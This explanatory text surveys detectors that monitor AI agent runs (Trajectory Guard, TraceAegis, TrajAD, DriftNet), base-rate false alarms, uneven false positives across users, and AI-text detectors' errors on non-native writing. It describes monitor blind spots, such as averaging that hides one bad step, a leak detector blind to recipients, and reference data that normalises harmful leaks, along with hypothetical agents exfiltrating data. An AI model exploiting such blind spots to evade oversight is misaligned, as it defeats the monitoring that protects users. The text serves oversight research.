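In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first treated bad runs as statistical outliers. He turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists over the run, and applied three standard anomaly detectors. He then built a specialised detector, also called Trajectory Guard. The test used 1,000 good runs and 836 bad ones, which GPT-5 made by inserting one to three inappropriate steps into good runs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged runs that were bad, recall is the share of bad runs that were flagged, and F1 combines the two. The false positive rates are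 estimated from the other figures.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | about 78% |
| One-Class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | about 73% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | about 8% |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | about 5% |

The first two detectors did no better than flagging every run, which would have given an F1 of 0.63. Advani blames the averaging, which hides a single bad step among many good ones.

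He then trained a model to match each run with its task, using runs from other tasks as examples of poor matches. This raised F1 to about 0.82 and, like outlier detection, required no examples of harm for training. Trajectory Guard combines this comparison with a second test, in which a small neural network trained on good runs reconstructs the sequence of steps. The reconstruction is less accurate when the sequence is unlike those runs. On a separate validation set, F1 was 0.75 for reconstruction alone, 0.82 for matching alone and 0.92 for both together.

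The comparison may overstate the advantage of matching, because many of the inserted steps were out of place by design. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract searches for new apps to download. Trajectory Guard also became less precise on runs of more than ten steps. Long valid sequences are harder to reconstruct, so Trajectory Guard is more likely to flag a harmless run just for being long.

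### Why mismatch is a better signal than rarity

An action can be rare because few people ask for the task that requires it. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in 0.2 percent of all runs, but in half of the runs where a user asks it to free up disk space. It sends an email to an outside address in 10 percent of all runs, but in 0.1 percent of runs where the user asks only for a document summary. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each action in nats, first across all runs and then given the task.

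| Action and task | Across all runs | Given the task |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder to free up disk space | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Emailing an outsider while summarising a document | 2.3 | 6.9 |

A monitor based on rarity alone would flag the deletion first, although the email is much more suspicious. Comparing each action with its task would put the email first. This still measures typicality, but against a more relevant reference distribution.

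A monitor can also ignore the detail that separates a harmful run from a harmless one. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector meant to catch agents leaking information from their memory. On harmless sessions, it flagged every run in which the agent recalled stored information before sending a message. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the user's team performs the same operations as one that leaks the deadline to an attacker. The two runs differ only in the recipient, whose address the detector did not use. Its false positive rate therefore depended on how often each model recalled stored information before sending a message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, for example, tended to do this.

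Checking whether an agent's actions match its task has limits too. If a user asks for something harmful and the agent does it, its actions match the task. An agent that solves a problem by an unexpected but sound method may appear to have departed from its task.

### How monitors define "normal"

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) count an agent's run as normal if its sequence of tool calls follows patterns seen in earlier normal runs and its steps make sense together. They tested the system on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that handles a company's purchase requests. If the hospital agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the order of tool calls is familiar but the choice does not fit the symptom. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the analysis, TraceAegis caught 148 of 150 such cases for the hospital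 agent.

The paper does not report false positive rates, but its precision and recall figures imply rates of about 3 percent for the clinic agent and 7 percent for the purchasing agent with DeepSeek-V3. Across the five language models tested, the rates ranged from about 1 to 36 percent. Both agents followed fairly fixed procedures, so a general-purpose assistant would probably be harder to monitor.

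In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with expert runs that a language model has checked for sound reasoning. They insert errors to create bad runs, then fine-tune a model on more than 60,000 runs, half good and half bad. TrajAD learns from both kinds, so it is not a pure anomaly detector. It had 82.9 percent precision and 82.5 percent recall. If these figures refer to the bad runs, about 17 percent of the good runs raised a false alarm.

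TrajAD also treats a run as anomalous if a shorter one would have achieved the same result. Flagging such runs can save computing time, but it could penalise an agent that checks its work twice. A flagged run may be merely inefficient, so TrajAD's error rates are not directly comparable with those of a monitor that looks for attacks.

A monitor that defines normal by past behaviour may flag a harmless run because nothing like it appears in the reference data, or pass a harmful one because that kind of harm is common there. Suppose a clinic's agent has always sent patients' symptoms to an outside company without permission. A monitor trained on its past runs would classify this as normal. In TraceAegis, new data can add patterns but never remove them, so the mistake would remain until someone corrected the reference data. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help much either, because the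 harmful runs are close to the centre of the distribution, and the monitor would flag many harmless runs before it caught the harmful ones.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare enough. Suppose an agent completes a million runs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a monitor detects 90 percent of the harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, it raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. The table shows the results at different false positive rates, including the 7 percent implied for TraceAegis on purchase requests.

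| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 7% | 900 | 69,930 | 1.3% |

Tests usually contain similar numbers of good and bad runs, which hides how often a detector's flags are wrong when bad runs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of bad runs and flags 1 percent of good ones. In a balanced test, about 99 percent of the runs it flags are bad, but if only one run in 1,000 is bad, that share falls to about 8 percent. Some detectors flag far more good runs than this. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one that flagged 66.7 percent of harmless runs.

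A monitor can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, people would have to review about 11,000 runs instead of a million, and the share of harmful runs among those they reviewed would rise from one in a thousand to one in twelve. But an alarm would only be a reason to look more closely, because a system that automatically blocked every flagged run would interrupt 11 harmless tasks for each harmful one it stopped.

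### Who gets the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. In the million-run example, suppose 5 percent of the harmless runs come from people with unusual habits, and the monitor flags 4 percent of those runs. This group accounts for 1,998 of the 9,990 false alarms, or a fifth. Everyone else has a false positive rate of about 0.84 percent. Someone in the group who used the agent 100 times a month would have about four harmless runs flagged, while other people who used it as often would average fewer than one.

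False positives in security monitoring are "rarely random", according to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). They tend to come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as engineers responding to an emergency or running a new program for the first time. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models investigating security logs also raised many false alarms, often because of odd names or a large volume of activity.

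Monitors of agents show a similar pattern. *DriftNet* (2026) examined the 14 false alarms of a detector trained to recognise hijacked agents. Six involved coding and six web browsing, including harmless security patches and visits to unfamiliar sites. None came from the 209 harmless medical runs. The detector gave 12 of the 14 a probability above 0.99 of being attacks, so a slightly stricter threshold would not have removed them.

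No published study appears to report false positive rates by dialect, language or type of user for anomaly detectors that monitor agents or model internals. Detectors that monitor activations may raise more false alarms on African American Language, because language models have higher loss on it and their activations may also differ from those in trusted cases written mostly in Standard American English. A monitor that reads only tool calls might not be affected by the user's dialect.

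The closest evidence comes from classifiers that label the content of text. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity classifier that flagged harmless AAL more often than harmless SAE at almost every threshold. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one emotion classifier had a false positive rate of 25 percent on text with few AAL features and 60 percent on text with many. The best models in that study also wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAL, but wrongly detected joy less often. Learned stereotypes may explain this pattern better than rarity, as with the negative adjectives that models associated with AAL. An anomaly detector trained only on normal cases could make different errors.

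*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recommends that developers publish rates of false alarms and missed harm for each language and dialect. Both rates matter because raising the threshold for one group would reduce its false alarms but could also leave it less protected. Adding the group's harmless runs to the reference data might work better, provided someone checks that they are harmless.

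### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can make the opposite mistake and flag human writing because it is predictable. Language models tend to write text with low perplexity, so some detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote it. These detectors may therefore misclassify the writing of people who use common words and simple sentences.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5 percent of the American ones. All seven misclassified the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

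To test whether word choice was responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary. Perplexity rose and the false positive rate fell to 12 percent. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays lowered their perplexity and raised their false positive rate to 57 percent. This is good evidence that the detectors relied on predictability. The size of the gap between the two groups is less certain, because the samples were small and the writers differed in age and in the questions they answered.

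However, non-native writing is not always more predictable. A limited vocabulary lowers perplexity, but unidiomatic phrases and grammatical mistakes can raise it. *Who Writes What* (2025) suggests that such mistakes may themselves lead detectors to flag a text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 mostly academic documents by non-native writers with versions edited by native speakers. The table shows how often five of the 13 detectors it tested flagged documents written before ChatGPT.

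| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing lowered MAGE's rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's, perhaps because correcting mistakes made the text easier to predict. This suggests that non-native phrasing does not always make text look machine-written. Log-likelihood's very high rates are probably due partly to a badly chosen threshold and partly to the measure itself. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it shows that detectors respond to editing but does not measure bias against non-native writers.

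Binoculars also uses likelihood, but it compares probabilities from different models instead of relying on a single score. Its low false positive rate suggests that the problem lies in how a detector uses likelihood. However, a detector also needs to catch AI-written text, and this experiment did not measure how much each one missed.

Predictability does not explain every difference between groups. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent of posts from general forums. When the researchers cut the posts to the same length, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average, as measured by perplexity, so the detector should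 have flagged them less often if predictability were the only cause. The forums also covered different topics, which may account for some of the gap.

Newer commercial detectors make far fewer errors on non-native writing. Pangram, which sells one, reports in its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) that its detector flagged none of Liang and colleagues' 91 TOEFL essays and 0.09 percent of a larger collection of writing by Asian university students. Pangram also reports that an updated version of GPTZero, a competitor, flagged 7.7 percent of the TOEFL essays.

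Independent evidence also suggests low false-positive rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both companies' detectors on applications to an American master's programme, about half of them from people who had studied at foreign institutions. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8 percent, counting only its high-confidence results, and Pangram did so for 0.3 percent. These figures combine all applicants, but even if every error had involved someone from the foreign-institution half, the rates for that group would have been about 1.6 and 0.6 percent, far below the 61 percent that Liang and colleagues found in 2023.
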